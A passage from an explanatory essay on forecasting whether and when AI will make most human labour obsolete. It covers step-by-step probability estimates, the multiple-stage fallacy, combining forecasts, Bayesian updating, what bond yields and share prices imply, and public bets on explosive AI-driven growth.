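| Step | Sceptic | Believer | Believer's figure divided by sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI can do desk work | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| B: Robots can do physical work | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| C: Firms deploy both widely | 15% | 70% | 4.7 |
| D: Nothing prevents it | 70% | 85% | 1.2 |
| All four | 2% | 45% | 22 |

Each figure needs a reason. The sceptic's 50% for desk work is close to the view of Erdil, whose median date for automating remote work was 2045. Her 15% for deployment reflects how long factories took to reorganise around electricity, and the chance that displaced workers will find other decently paid work. The believer expects new firms built around AI to drive out old ones, and AI to do much of the work of installing itself.

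The believer and the sceptic disagree most about deployment. If the sceptic accepted only the believer's figure for deployment, her forecast would rise from 2% to 10%. Accepting only his figure for desk work, or only his figure for robots, would raise it to 4%. Real economists seem to disagree in a similar way, since Karger and colleagues found in a variance decomposition that there was much more disagreement about AI's effects than about its progress.

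Deployment is also where the evidence is weakest. RAND's review rates the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, but rates forecasts of economic impact low. Even the high ratings reflect only how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. That independence is also uncertain, because the same few language models may have moved surveys, markets and forecasting models alike.

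The review also needs checking. Language models wrote most of the text and RAND's staff corrected it, but it still wrongly describes full automation of labour (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, when the survey asked only about feasibility. A forecaster who trusted this description would think the FAOL date already allowed for slow adoption, and might leave out step C.

### Allowing for dates

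A single figure for deployment doesn't account for when the technology will be ready. If it is ready in 2030, firms have 16 years to adopt it by 2046, but if it is ready in 2042, they have four.

*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) estimates separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge jobs and how long it will then take to do half of knowledge work in practice. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the delay after that will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. To estimate the delay, he starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and halves that time because AI has spread faster so far.

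The table combines his figures, on the assumption that the delay doesn't depend on when the AI arrives and that the chances rise evenly between the points he gives.

| AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs | Chance | Chance that it does half of them by 2046 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25% | At least 50% | 12.5% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | At least 50% | 12.5% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | About 34% | 8.5% |
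| Later or never | 25% | About 0% | 0% |

The total is about a third, or somewhat more if many of the longer delays last only 10 to 15 years. This estimate covers half of knowledge work, which is far less than most paid work, so it is not a forecast of obsolescence. But it shows how someone who thinks AI will probably be capable enough by 2034 can still doubt that it will have taken over most office work by 2046.

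### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the step-by-step method much further, using ten steps to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the necessary algorithms, a 60% chance of good, cheap robots, a 70% chance that regulation would not derail progress, and a 70% chance that war would not. Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4%.

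A typical step on the list of ten has a probability of about 58%, since 0.58 to the tenth power is about 0.004, or 0.4%. If every step were 80% likely, the probability of all ten would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. Slightly underestimating each step can therefore make the final probability far too low.

*Multiple stage fallacy* sets out the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for why such numbers often come out too low. Its main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's original figures implied at most a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two and winning, but prediction markets put his chance of winning at 75%.

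The article describes three errors. Forecasters fail to imagine how much they would have changed their minds if the earlier steps had happened. They treat every step as necessary when there may be a way around it. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome seem unlikely by adding steps.

The sceptic in the example may have made the first error. Suppose she imagines a 2040 in which AI does desk work well and robots clean unfamiliar kitchens. In that world she has been too pessimistic about AI twice, and her 15% for deployment is based on the same view of AI. If she raises her figure for robots to 60% and for deployment to 30%, her forecast triples to 6%.

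She may also have ignored a way around step B. If AI took over all desk work and the displaced people competed for manual jobs, pay for those jobs might fall below the cost of living even without robots. If the believer gave this a 10% chance in worlds where robots fail, his 45% would rise by 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.85, or about 1.6 percentage points. This correction is small, but other forecasts may leave out bigger ones.

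However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* conditional on the steps before it, so a critic who calls their estimate a multiple-stage fallacy still has to show which number is too low. A commenter on the forum version of the paper made a better objection, which was that the 60% for algorithms already drew on evidence of how often complicated projects go wrong in practice, yet later steps seemed to lower the estimate again for some of the same difficulties.

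Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had criticised, defends it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He points out that businesses routinely predict how many website visitors will become customers by estimating the share that completes each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. His example is a good argument for the method where there is data, such as a shop's records of how many visitors reach the checkout. There is no comparable data on the deployment of human-level robots, because no economy has yet deployed them.

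For labour obsolescence, the best approach is probably to multiply the probabilities of a few broad steps and compare the product with a direct guess. If the product is 2% and the guess is 15%, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason is more useful than averaging them.

### The danger of one vivid story

A detailed story about the future can produce the opposite mistake by seeming more likely than it is. In one imagined story, AI starts writing better AI in 2028, the new AI designs cheap robots in 2030, and offices and factories are empty by 2036. Each event leads naturally to the next, so the whole story seems about as likely as any one part. But a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of coming true as told.

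People tend to overestimate the chance that every stage of a plan will succeed, according to the blog Farnam Street. They start from the chance of success at one stage and don't lower it enough for the others. Splitting a forecast into steps corrects this, which is a reason to follow Yudkowsky's advice only in part.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of danger from advanced AI, raises this problem with *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind. The scenario's writers chose the most plausible next event at each step. Builders who plan a renovation this way usually finish late, because they allow no time for the many delays that are each unlikely. The commentary adds that, as far as its writer knows, nobody associated with *AI 2027* expected events to move as fast as the scenario describes.

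In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs in 2031, and more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s. Yet the calculation above gives only about a 25% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work alone by the end of 2039. The two forecasts are consistent, because the most likely of many scenarios can still be unlikely, but a reader who remembers only the scenario will expect obsolescence much too soon.

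*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many routes to the same outcome can also inflate a forecast. If a believer thinks of ten ways labour could become obsolete and gives each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, provided the ten are independent. But most of them would probably need the same breakthrough in robotics, which would make the combined chance lower than 65%.

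### Converting a 20-year forecast into a 10-year one

Musk's earliest date for optional work is 2035 and Dorr's date is 2045, so comparing forecasts often means converting between horizons. The simplest way is to assume that the chance is the same every year, as long as the event hasn't happened yet. If *P* is the probability over *n* years, the yearly chance *h* is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

If the chance is the same each year, a 50% chance within 20 years implies an annual chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or about 3.4%. The chance within ten years is then 1 − 0.966^10, or 29%.

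| Within 20 years | Each year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 68% |

Halving the 20-year probability to estimate the 10-year one works well when the probability is small but badly when it is large, because an event that happens in the first decade can't happen again in the second.

A constant yearly chance suits events such as earthquakes better than it suits labour obsolescence. With unemployment at 4%, there is almost no chance that few people will be able to earn a living in 2027, yet a constant yearly chance would put it at 3.4%. If AI improves faster and faster, most of the risk lies in the later years. For example, if the yearly chance doubles every four years and the total over 20 years is still 50%, the yearly chance rises from about 0.4% to about 11%, and the chance within ten years is 10% instead of 29%.

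Some forecasters do expect acceleration. In one of their models, Lifland and colleagues assume that the extra speed AI gives programmers grows exponentially. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Someone who takes all three seriously can give each its own forecast and then weight them, as in this invented example:

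| Progress | Weight | Obsolescence by 2036 | Obsolescence by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 30% | 1% | 5% |
| Continues | 50% | 4% | 30% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 35% | 75% |
| Weighted average | | 9% | 32% |

Acceleration accounts for three-quarters of the probability by 2036 but only about half by 2046, so a ten-year forecast depends mostly on whether AI will speed up its own development. Converting the 32% at a constant yearly rate would have given 17% by 2036, almost twice the figure in the table.

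### Combining different people's forecasts

Suppose that three people put the chance of obsolescence by 2046 at 1%, 10% and 60%. Their average is 24% and their median is 10%. Another common method is to average odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), which here are 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.5. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

(0.0101 × 0.111 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.119

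and odds of 0.119 correspond to a probability of 0.119/1.119, or 11%.

Whether to use the average or the geometric mean could affect which bet to take. At odds of 4 to 1, where the break-even probability is 20%, someone who trusts the average should bet on obsolescence, while someone who trusts the geometric mean should bet against it.

The methods differ in how they treat extreme answers. If the first person says 0.1% instead of 1%, the average falls only from 23.7% to 23.4%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 11% to 5%. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory, because 0.1% is a much stronger claim than 1%, but only if the people who give extreme answers mean them and have good reasons. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however confident everyone else is.

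This made the method unusable for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried limiting the extreme values, and found that the geometric mean of odds gave roughly the same results as the ordinary average once he had raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%. This suggests that ordinary averaging loses much of the information in confident forecasts.

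The better method depends on why people disagree. If each of the three has a different theory of the economy, and each theory is equally likely to be right, the average is correct, because the chance of obsolescence is one-third of 1% plus one-third of 10% plus one-third of 60%. If they share a theory and differ because of random errors of judgement, the geometric mean of odds is usually better, since it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Disagreements about obsolescence look more like the first case, which favours a figure nearer 24% than 11%. But one very overconfident person can raise the average by up to 33 points, so the reasoning behind the 60% forecast is worth checking.

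Forecasters who split the question into steps should combine their final answers, not their figures for each step. The average of the sceptic's 2% and the believer's 45% is 24%. If they instead average their figures for each step and multiply the results, they get 0.725 × 0.6 × 0.425 × 0.775, or only 14%. The second calculation treats the steps as independent, but someone who is right to be optimistic about robots is probably also right to be optimistic about deployment. The same mistake makes long chains of steps come out too low.

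### Updating on a year of low unemployment

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecast should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose that someone gives obsolescence by 2046 a 30% chance, and US unemployment then stays below 8% for a year. She thinks that such a year was 80% likely if obsolescence is coming and 97% likely if it isn't. Her new probability is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.97) = 0.24/0.919 ≈ 26%

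A quiet year lowers her forecast only a little because she expected one either way. If unemployment had gone above 8%, she would have raised her forecast to 74% (0.06/0.081), using the same figures.

That jump depends heavily on the 3% chance of high unemployment without obsolescence. Unemployment passed 8% in 2009 and 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. If she thinks an ordinary recession or another shock has a 10% chance of pushing it that high, the bad year raises her forecast only to 46%.

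The 80% should also change over time. Almost everyone who expects obsolescence in the 2040s expects low unemployment in 2027, so 95% may be more reasonable for that year. Low unemployment in 2027 would then lower a 30% forecast only to about 29%. By 2040, low unemployment would be very surprising if obsolescence were only six years away. If the figure for that year were 20%, low unemployment would lower a 30% forecast to 8%. A sceptic who lowers her forecast by the same amount after every year of low unemployment therefore gives the early years too much weight.

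### Choosing better indicators

Strong evidence that arrives in 2040 won't be much use to someone choosing a career or a pension now. A good indicator can be checked soon, and believers and sceptics expect it to show different results. The table starts from a forecast of 30% and uses invented probabilities for what will happen by the end of 2030.

| By the end of 2030 | Chance if obsolescence is coming by 2046 | Chance if not | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
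|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long software projects alone | 97% | 85% | 33% | 8% |
| US unemployment passes 8% | 25% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| Robots clean unfamiliar homes unaided, for less than a cleaner's wage | 60% | 15% | 63% | 17% |
| Employment halves in ten large occupations while their output grows | 50% | 8% | 73% | 19% |

We would learn little if AI completed the software projects, because both sides expect it to, and much more if it failed. RAND's review suggests reconsidering long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or does more than half of AI research. These are sensible signs that AGI is close, but they mostly concern step A, and the sceptic and the believer disagree much less about that step than about deployment.

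Employment in the listed occupations is the best indicator in the table because it tests deployment directly. The condition that output grows is important because a recession can halve employment in an industry by halving what customers buy. Requiring ten occupations also helps, since one shrinking occupation is compatible with almost any forecast. Call-centre employment, for example, is already well below its earlier trend.

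These indicators are not independent, so forecasters should not apply the table's figures one after another. If robots can clean any home, cleaners will probably be among the occupations that shrink, and counting both results in full would count the same advance in robotics twice. Forecasters should instead ask how likely the second result was, given the first.

RAND's researchers warn against using indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but governments did not change course dramatically after any of these results. A forecaster still has good reason to write down her probabilities in advance, because in 2030 a believer could easily say that he always expected robots to take longer, and a sceptic could say that those ten occupations were bound to shrink anyway.

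## What interest rates and share prices imply

Unlike survey respondents, investors can lose a great deal of money if their forecasts for 2045 are wrong. Some economists argue that if enough investors expected AI to transform the economy, long-term interest rates would already be very high. In late 2026 these rates are higher than they have been for many years, but still close to what ordinary economic growth would produce. This is good evidence that investors aren't sure of an AI boom. It is much weaker evidence about jobs, because the end of paid work could push interest rates in either direction.

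### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

People save partly to move money from richer years to poorer ones. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save now and may want to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2040 also has little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that either belief would make lenders scarce. The *real interest rate*, the interest rate minus expected inflation, would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. It would rise when people began to expect the change, possibly many years before it happened.

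The standard formula is

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

where

- *r* is the real interest rate
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want each year for waiting, even if they don't expect to get richer
- θ is aversion to uneven consumption, the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to someone who becomes 1% richer
- *g* is the expected yearly growth in what each person consumes.

If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who can spend twice as much. When people expect to be 2% richer next year, a dollar next year is worth about 2% less to them than a dollar now. They will lend only if they get 2% to make up for that, plus a little for their impatience. With impatience of 1%, the formula gives:

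| Expected growth | Real interest rate if θ is 1 | Real interest rate if θ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 3% | 5% |
| 10% a year | 11% | 21% |

A risk of extinction affects interest rates the same way extra impatience does, so a 2% chance each year adds about two percentage points to the real interest rate. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as growth of more than 30% a year, which would imply a real interest rate above 31% even in the lower column.

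### What yields were in late 2026

The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose value rises with consumer prices. Their yield is therefore a real interest rate, the yearly return above inflation to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond until it is repaid. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% on 3 December 2026 (Lange 2026), and 30-year TIPS, which run well past Dorr's date of 2045, yielded 3.19% on 23 November (*US-Anleihen* 2026).

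With impatience of 1% and θ of 1, a yield of 3.19% implies expected growth of about 2.2% a year. Chow and colleagues first made this comparison in January 2023 and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong about it.

However, yields respond surprisingly little to a boom that is possible but not certain. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year until the end of 2041, and then has a chance *p* of growing by 10% a year for the next 15 years. If it doesn't, growth stays at 2%. For simplicity, treat the bond as a single payment after 30 years. Its price today, for each dollar repaid, is

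(1 − *p*) × e^(−0.9) + *p* × e^(−2.1)

The exponents are 30 years at 3%, and 15 years at 3% followed by 15 at 11%. The yields are:

| Chance of a boom from 2042 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 7.0% |

A bond's payment is worth most to people if they stay relatively poor, so that outcome has the most influence on the price. The actual yield of 3.19% fits about an 8% chance of a boom if impatience is 1%, and about a 27% chance if it is 0.5%. Nobody can measure impatience that precisely. Yields near 3% are therefore strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of a boom, but very weak evidence against their giving it a one-in-four chance.

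### The link between growth and interest rates in the past

Chow and colleagues also tested the formula by comparing the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each economy's growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth.

These comparisons contain less information than the number of points on the graphs suggests. Canada's data run from 1991 to 2022, so they include 12 20-year periods, but each period shares nearly all its years with the next. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report other tests. They used professional forecasters' inflation predictions to estimate real interest rates in 89 countries. They also looked at how rates responded when forecasters changed their growth expectations, and when companies received unusually valuable patents. All these tests gave similar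 results.

Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and interest rates. Many used short-term rates, which central banks set to manage the economy, and raising these rates slows growth. Long-term rates are a better test of the theory. But no rich country in the data has grown by 10% a year for decades, let alone 30%, so applying the relationship to an AI boom means extrapolating far beyond past experience.

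### Other forces that move yields

The 30-year TIPS yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and has since risen by almost four percentage points. That rise alone does not establish that investors now expect AI to make most human labour obsolete within 10 to 20 years.

Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, explains much of the rise without AI. The Federal Reserve bought a large share of all TIPS during the pandemic, which pushed yields below zero. It then stopped buying. Investors also worry about inflation and government borrowing. According to an earlier *US-Anleihen* report, the ten-year yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days in November 2026 because traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. In the table above, a 10% chance of an AI boom moves the 30-year yield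 by about the same amount.

AI can also raise yields without anyone expecting a boom. Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* points out that AI companies' demand for finance may push up borrowing costs for everyone. High yields have also misled before. The ten-year TIPS yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com bubble.

### How bond yields react to new AI models

One way to separate AI's effect from these other forces is to look at short periods around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this for major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They measured how US bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side.

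Bond yields fell when new AI models were released, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen.

To check for coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, chance alone would produce a result as extreme as theirs about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. The evidence is stronger when they separate good news from bad. Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI around the time of 17 releases, and these releases account for most of the fall in yields. The sample is still small, and the result loses statistical significance if certain pairs or trios of releases are left out.

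The simplest model implies that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. It's hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic about growth because AI was improving faster than expected.

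Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations:

- **Unequal gains.** Shareholders get richer, but the people who buy safe bonds expect to get poorer and so save more.
- **A glut of savings.** AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain, partly in government bonds.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the United States more likely to repay what it owes, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

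The cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases, which counts against the last explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This may support the first explanation, since we would expect that difference if investors thought closed models would concentrate the gains in fewer hands, but it may have other causes.

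### How the end of paid work could lower interest rates

The possibility of unequal gains is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use interest rates to forecast labour obsolescence. The *g* in the formula stands for consumption growth among the people whose saving sets the price of bonds. Suppose they live mainly on wages and expect those wages to halve over 20 years, a fall of about 3.4% a year. With the same impatience and θ as before, the real interest rate would be

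1% − 3.4% = −2.4%

even if the economy as a whole were growing very fast.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. Take a worker who thinks AI is equally likely to triple her income or halve it. On average, she expects to be 75% richer. But compared with today, an extra dollar would be worth a third as much to her if her income tripled and twice as much if it halved, for an average of 1.17 times its current value. She should therefore save more, in case her income halves.

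The economist Caleb Maresca has built a full model of this kind (the abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). When AI automates most labour in his model, annual growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The gap between the return on shares and the safe rate widens from 6 percentage points to more than 20.

His earlier paper, Maresca (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. In it, people expect the gains from transformative AI to go to whoever owns capital when it arrives, so they compete to accumulate capital, which drives up interest rates well before the technology exists. Blockworks reports him saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". A yield of about 3% could therefore mean that investors expect nothing unusual, or that they expect obsolescence but its opposing effects on saving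 roughly cancel out.

Growth may also bring products that people can't buy today. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life might go on sale in 2040, people could have good reason to save for it now, however rich they expected to be.

### Whether traders look that far ahead

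Bond prices may also not reflect long-range forecasts because few traders can profit from them. A fund manager who is sure that AI will transform the economy in the 2040s might bet that yields will rise, only for other investors not to agree with her until 2038. If yields fall by one percentage point in the meantime, she could lose about 15% of the amount she has bet, and clients who review her results every quarter may leave long before she is proved right.

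Believers in transformative AI would also need a lot of money to move prices by themselves. Investors hold $31.8 trillion of tradable US government debt, so $10 billion would be only 0.03% of the market.

The usual reply is that a large, lasting mistake in such an important market would attract more and more money from people who noticed it. Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that some traders pay attention to AI. But reacting to a new model within weeks is much easier than judging what the economy will be like in 2046.

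### Why share prices say little about labour

High share prices for AI companies show that investors expect large profits, but these companies can make large profits without replacing any workers. If 100 million office workers each kept their job and used an AI assistant that cost their employer $200 a month, the companies selling it would take in $240 billion a year.

AI could also make human labour obsolete without making AI companies very profitable. If several companies sold equally good AI workers, competition might push the price down to little more than the cost of electricity and chips. The gains would then go mostly to customers, or to the owners of land and energy.

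Even a boom in the whole economy has an unclear effect on share prices, as Chow and colleagues point out. Suppose a company's dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, and ignore risk. Its shares are then worth the yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*. If θ is 1, *r* − *g* equals impatience, so faster growth doesn't change the price. If θ is 2 and impatience is 1%, shares are worth 33 times the dividend when growth is 2%, but only 9 times when it is 10%. Future profits are larger, but investors who expect to be rich anyway will pay less for them today. A risk of extinction would lower the price further.

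Shares may also be expensive because people buy them as insurance. A worker who fears that AI will take her job may pay more for AI shares than they are worth as an investment, because they would pay off when she most needed money.

The falls in share prices in autumn 2026 are just as hard to interpret. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would pay for AI, what return they would get, and whether politicians would slow the building of data centres. None of these worries is about whether machines can do people's work. Higher interest rates alone can also lower share prices. If investors want a 6% return instead of 5% from a company whose dividends grow by 2% a year, its shares lose a quarter of their value, even if its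 profits don't change.

Comparing share prices across companies might reveal more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests that investors who expected such AI would pay less for businesses whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. A fall in the shares of consulting and outsourcing firms relative to the rest of the market would be better evidence of that expectation than a rise in chipmakers' shares, but it wouldn't show whether the firms' staff could find other work.

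### Investing on the forecast

Someone who believes that transformative AI will raise interest rates can bet on it by selling long-term bonds short. She borrows the bonds, sells them and buys them back later, at a lower price if she is right. One fund of US government bonds with more than 20 years to run loses about 14.9% of its value for each percentage-point rise in yields, according to *TLT Treasury-ETF* (2026). If she sells $10,000 of the fund short, she gains about $1,490 if yields rise by a point and loses about as much if they fall by a point.

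While she waits, she owes the lender the fund's yield of 5.5% a year. If she earns 3.9% on the cash from the sale, she loses about $160 a year. To break even over ten years, before fees, she would need yields to rise by about 1.1 percentage points. The fund holds ordinary bonds, not TIPS, so their yields include expected inflation. If AI made goods cheaper and investors came to expect less inflation, real interest rates could rise without her bet making any money.

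If she buys a put option on the fund, she has the right to sell it at a fixed price until a certain date, and the most she can lose is what she paid for the option. In a made-up example, suppose an option costs $1 and pays $20 if yields pass 10%. She would break even on average if the chance of that were 5%, so the option is a good bet if she thinks the chance is 10%. But exchange-traded options usually expire within about three years, so someone with a 20-year forecast would have to keep buying new ones and might lose her money many times before one paid off.

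An accountant who expects AI to take her job could buy shares in AI companies, chipmakers or electricity producers, which might make up for some of her lost wages. If she earns $80,000 a year and puts $20,000 into AI shares that rise tenfold, her gain of $180,000 will replace a little over two years' pay. She would also need to choose companies that keep their profits, and hope that the government doesn't tax most of those profits away.

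Some forecasters who expect rapid AI progress prefer these investments to large personal bets. They expect markets to offer better odds on extreme outcomes than a sceptical acquaintance would, and they can invest far more than most individuals would bet against them. They don't have to trust another person to pay up in 2046, and can sell whenever they change their minds. They can also profit as soon as other investors agree with them, while money is still useful, whereas a personal bet may pay out only after paid work has ended.

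The drawback of these investments is that their returns depend on yields and share prices, not on whether people can still earn a living by working. An investor who bet on higher yields could be right that most human labour would become obsolete and still lose money if frightened workers saved so much that interest rates fell.

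## Bets on AI and the economy, and what settles them

Two people who bet with each other on AI can choose which statistic decides who wins, whereas an investor depends on whatever link exists between share prices and jobs. The written rule for deciding the winner is called the *resolution criterion*, and a good one is hard to write. The best-known bets on AI's economic effects concern growth, unemployment and test scores, all of which could change a great deal while most people still worked for a living.

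The table gives the terms for the side that expects more change.

| What that side needs | Stakes | Break-even probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per person jumps 15% by the end of 2033 | Risks $60,000 to win $240,000 | 20% | Open |
| At least one of 17 signs of a "normal" economy fails by February 2029 | Would risk $5,000 to win $5,000 | 50% | Offer only, no bet |
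| US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027 | Risks $1,000 to win $2,000 | 33% | Open |
| AI passes at least two of seven milestones by January 2026 | Risked $500 to win $500 | 50% | Opponents conceded in 2023 |
| The same by January 2030 | Risked $1,500 to win $500 | 75% | Opponents conceded in 2023 |

### A 15% jump in output per person

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the largest bet, which five people agreed on X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet on fast growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against it. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter *Q* up to the end of 2033,

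output per person in *Q* ≥ 1.15 × the highest quarterly figure up to *Q* − 4

where output per person is real GDP divided by the population, and *Q* − 4 is the same quarter a year earlier.

Comparing output per person with its previous peak protects Moll's side. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a pandemic and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 17.6%, but people would be no richer on average than before the pandemic. Under these terms, it would have to reach 115. MacAskill posted a clause that protects his side by counting only humans as people. Without it, if statisticians added AI systems to the population, the economy could double while measured output per person stayed the same.

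The bettors also set rules for revisions, because the government corrects its GDP figures several times. MacAskill's side wins as soon as any official release shows a qualifying quarter, but if the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5%, they wait for the third estimate. No later revision reopens the bet. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. The bettors haven't chosen one yet, which is a weakness because people already arguing over $300,000 may not agree on who is neutral.

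The threshold is so high that MacAskill's side could lose even if AI transformed office work. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030* describes three scenarios that Anthropic's economists published in 2026. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself. Even this might not be enough for MacAskill's side, because the 15% is growth in the whole economy rather than per person. If the population grew by 0.5%, output per person would grow by 1.15/1.005 − 1, or 14.4%. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet GDP is only 8.3% higher than it would be without AI.

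A win would also not show what had happened to jobs. The American economy grew by 18.9% in 1942, as a reader of deBoer's newsletter points out, and wartime factories were very short of workers. Growth of 15% without a war would suggest much more strongly that machines had replaced workers, since Korinek and Suh's simulated economy grows by 18% a year once machines do all the work. But someone would still have to check wages and employment to see whether people had shared in the boom as workers or only as owners.

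GDP may not even be a good measure of how much technology has changed. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the other way round. Real consumption, the largest part of GDP, grows at the average rate of all the goods people buy, weighted by how much they spend on each. Suppose that robots make manufactured goods 50% more plentiful every year, that people spend 10% of their money on them, and that everything else grows by 2%. Growth is then

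0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%

which is less than half of what MacAskill's side needs. New products cause a further problem. An invention can make people much better off, but unless its quantity then grows faster than the average, it adds nothing to measured growth.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes two older bets with the same 4 to 1 odds but a harder target and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, bet Ted Sanders and the economist Bryan Caplan in 2023 that world output would rise 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Caplan doubts that output can grow so fast when a builder may wait ten years for permits. The bet with Sanders also pays Barnett if world energy use passes 130% of its previous peak. This partly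 protects him from Trammell's problem, since robots and data centres would use energy whether or not GDP reflected what they produced.

### Seventeen signs of a normal economy

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander, whose forecasts appear in *My AI Opinions*, a $5,000 bet that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. deBoer defined "normal" with 17 conditions, all of which must be true on 14 February 2029 for him to win. Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have traded on each condition. The table lists seven of them, with their April 2026 prices from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

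| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years | 78% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together lose no more than 45% of their jobs | 85% |
| Real GDP stays between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
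| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| Pay in computer and mathematical occupations falls by no more than 60% after inflation | 92% |

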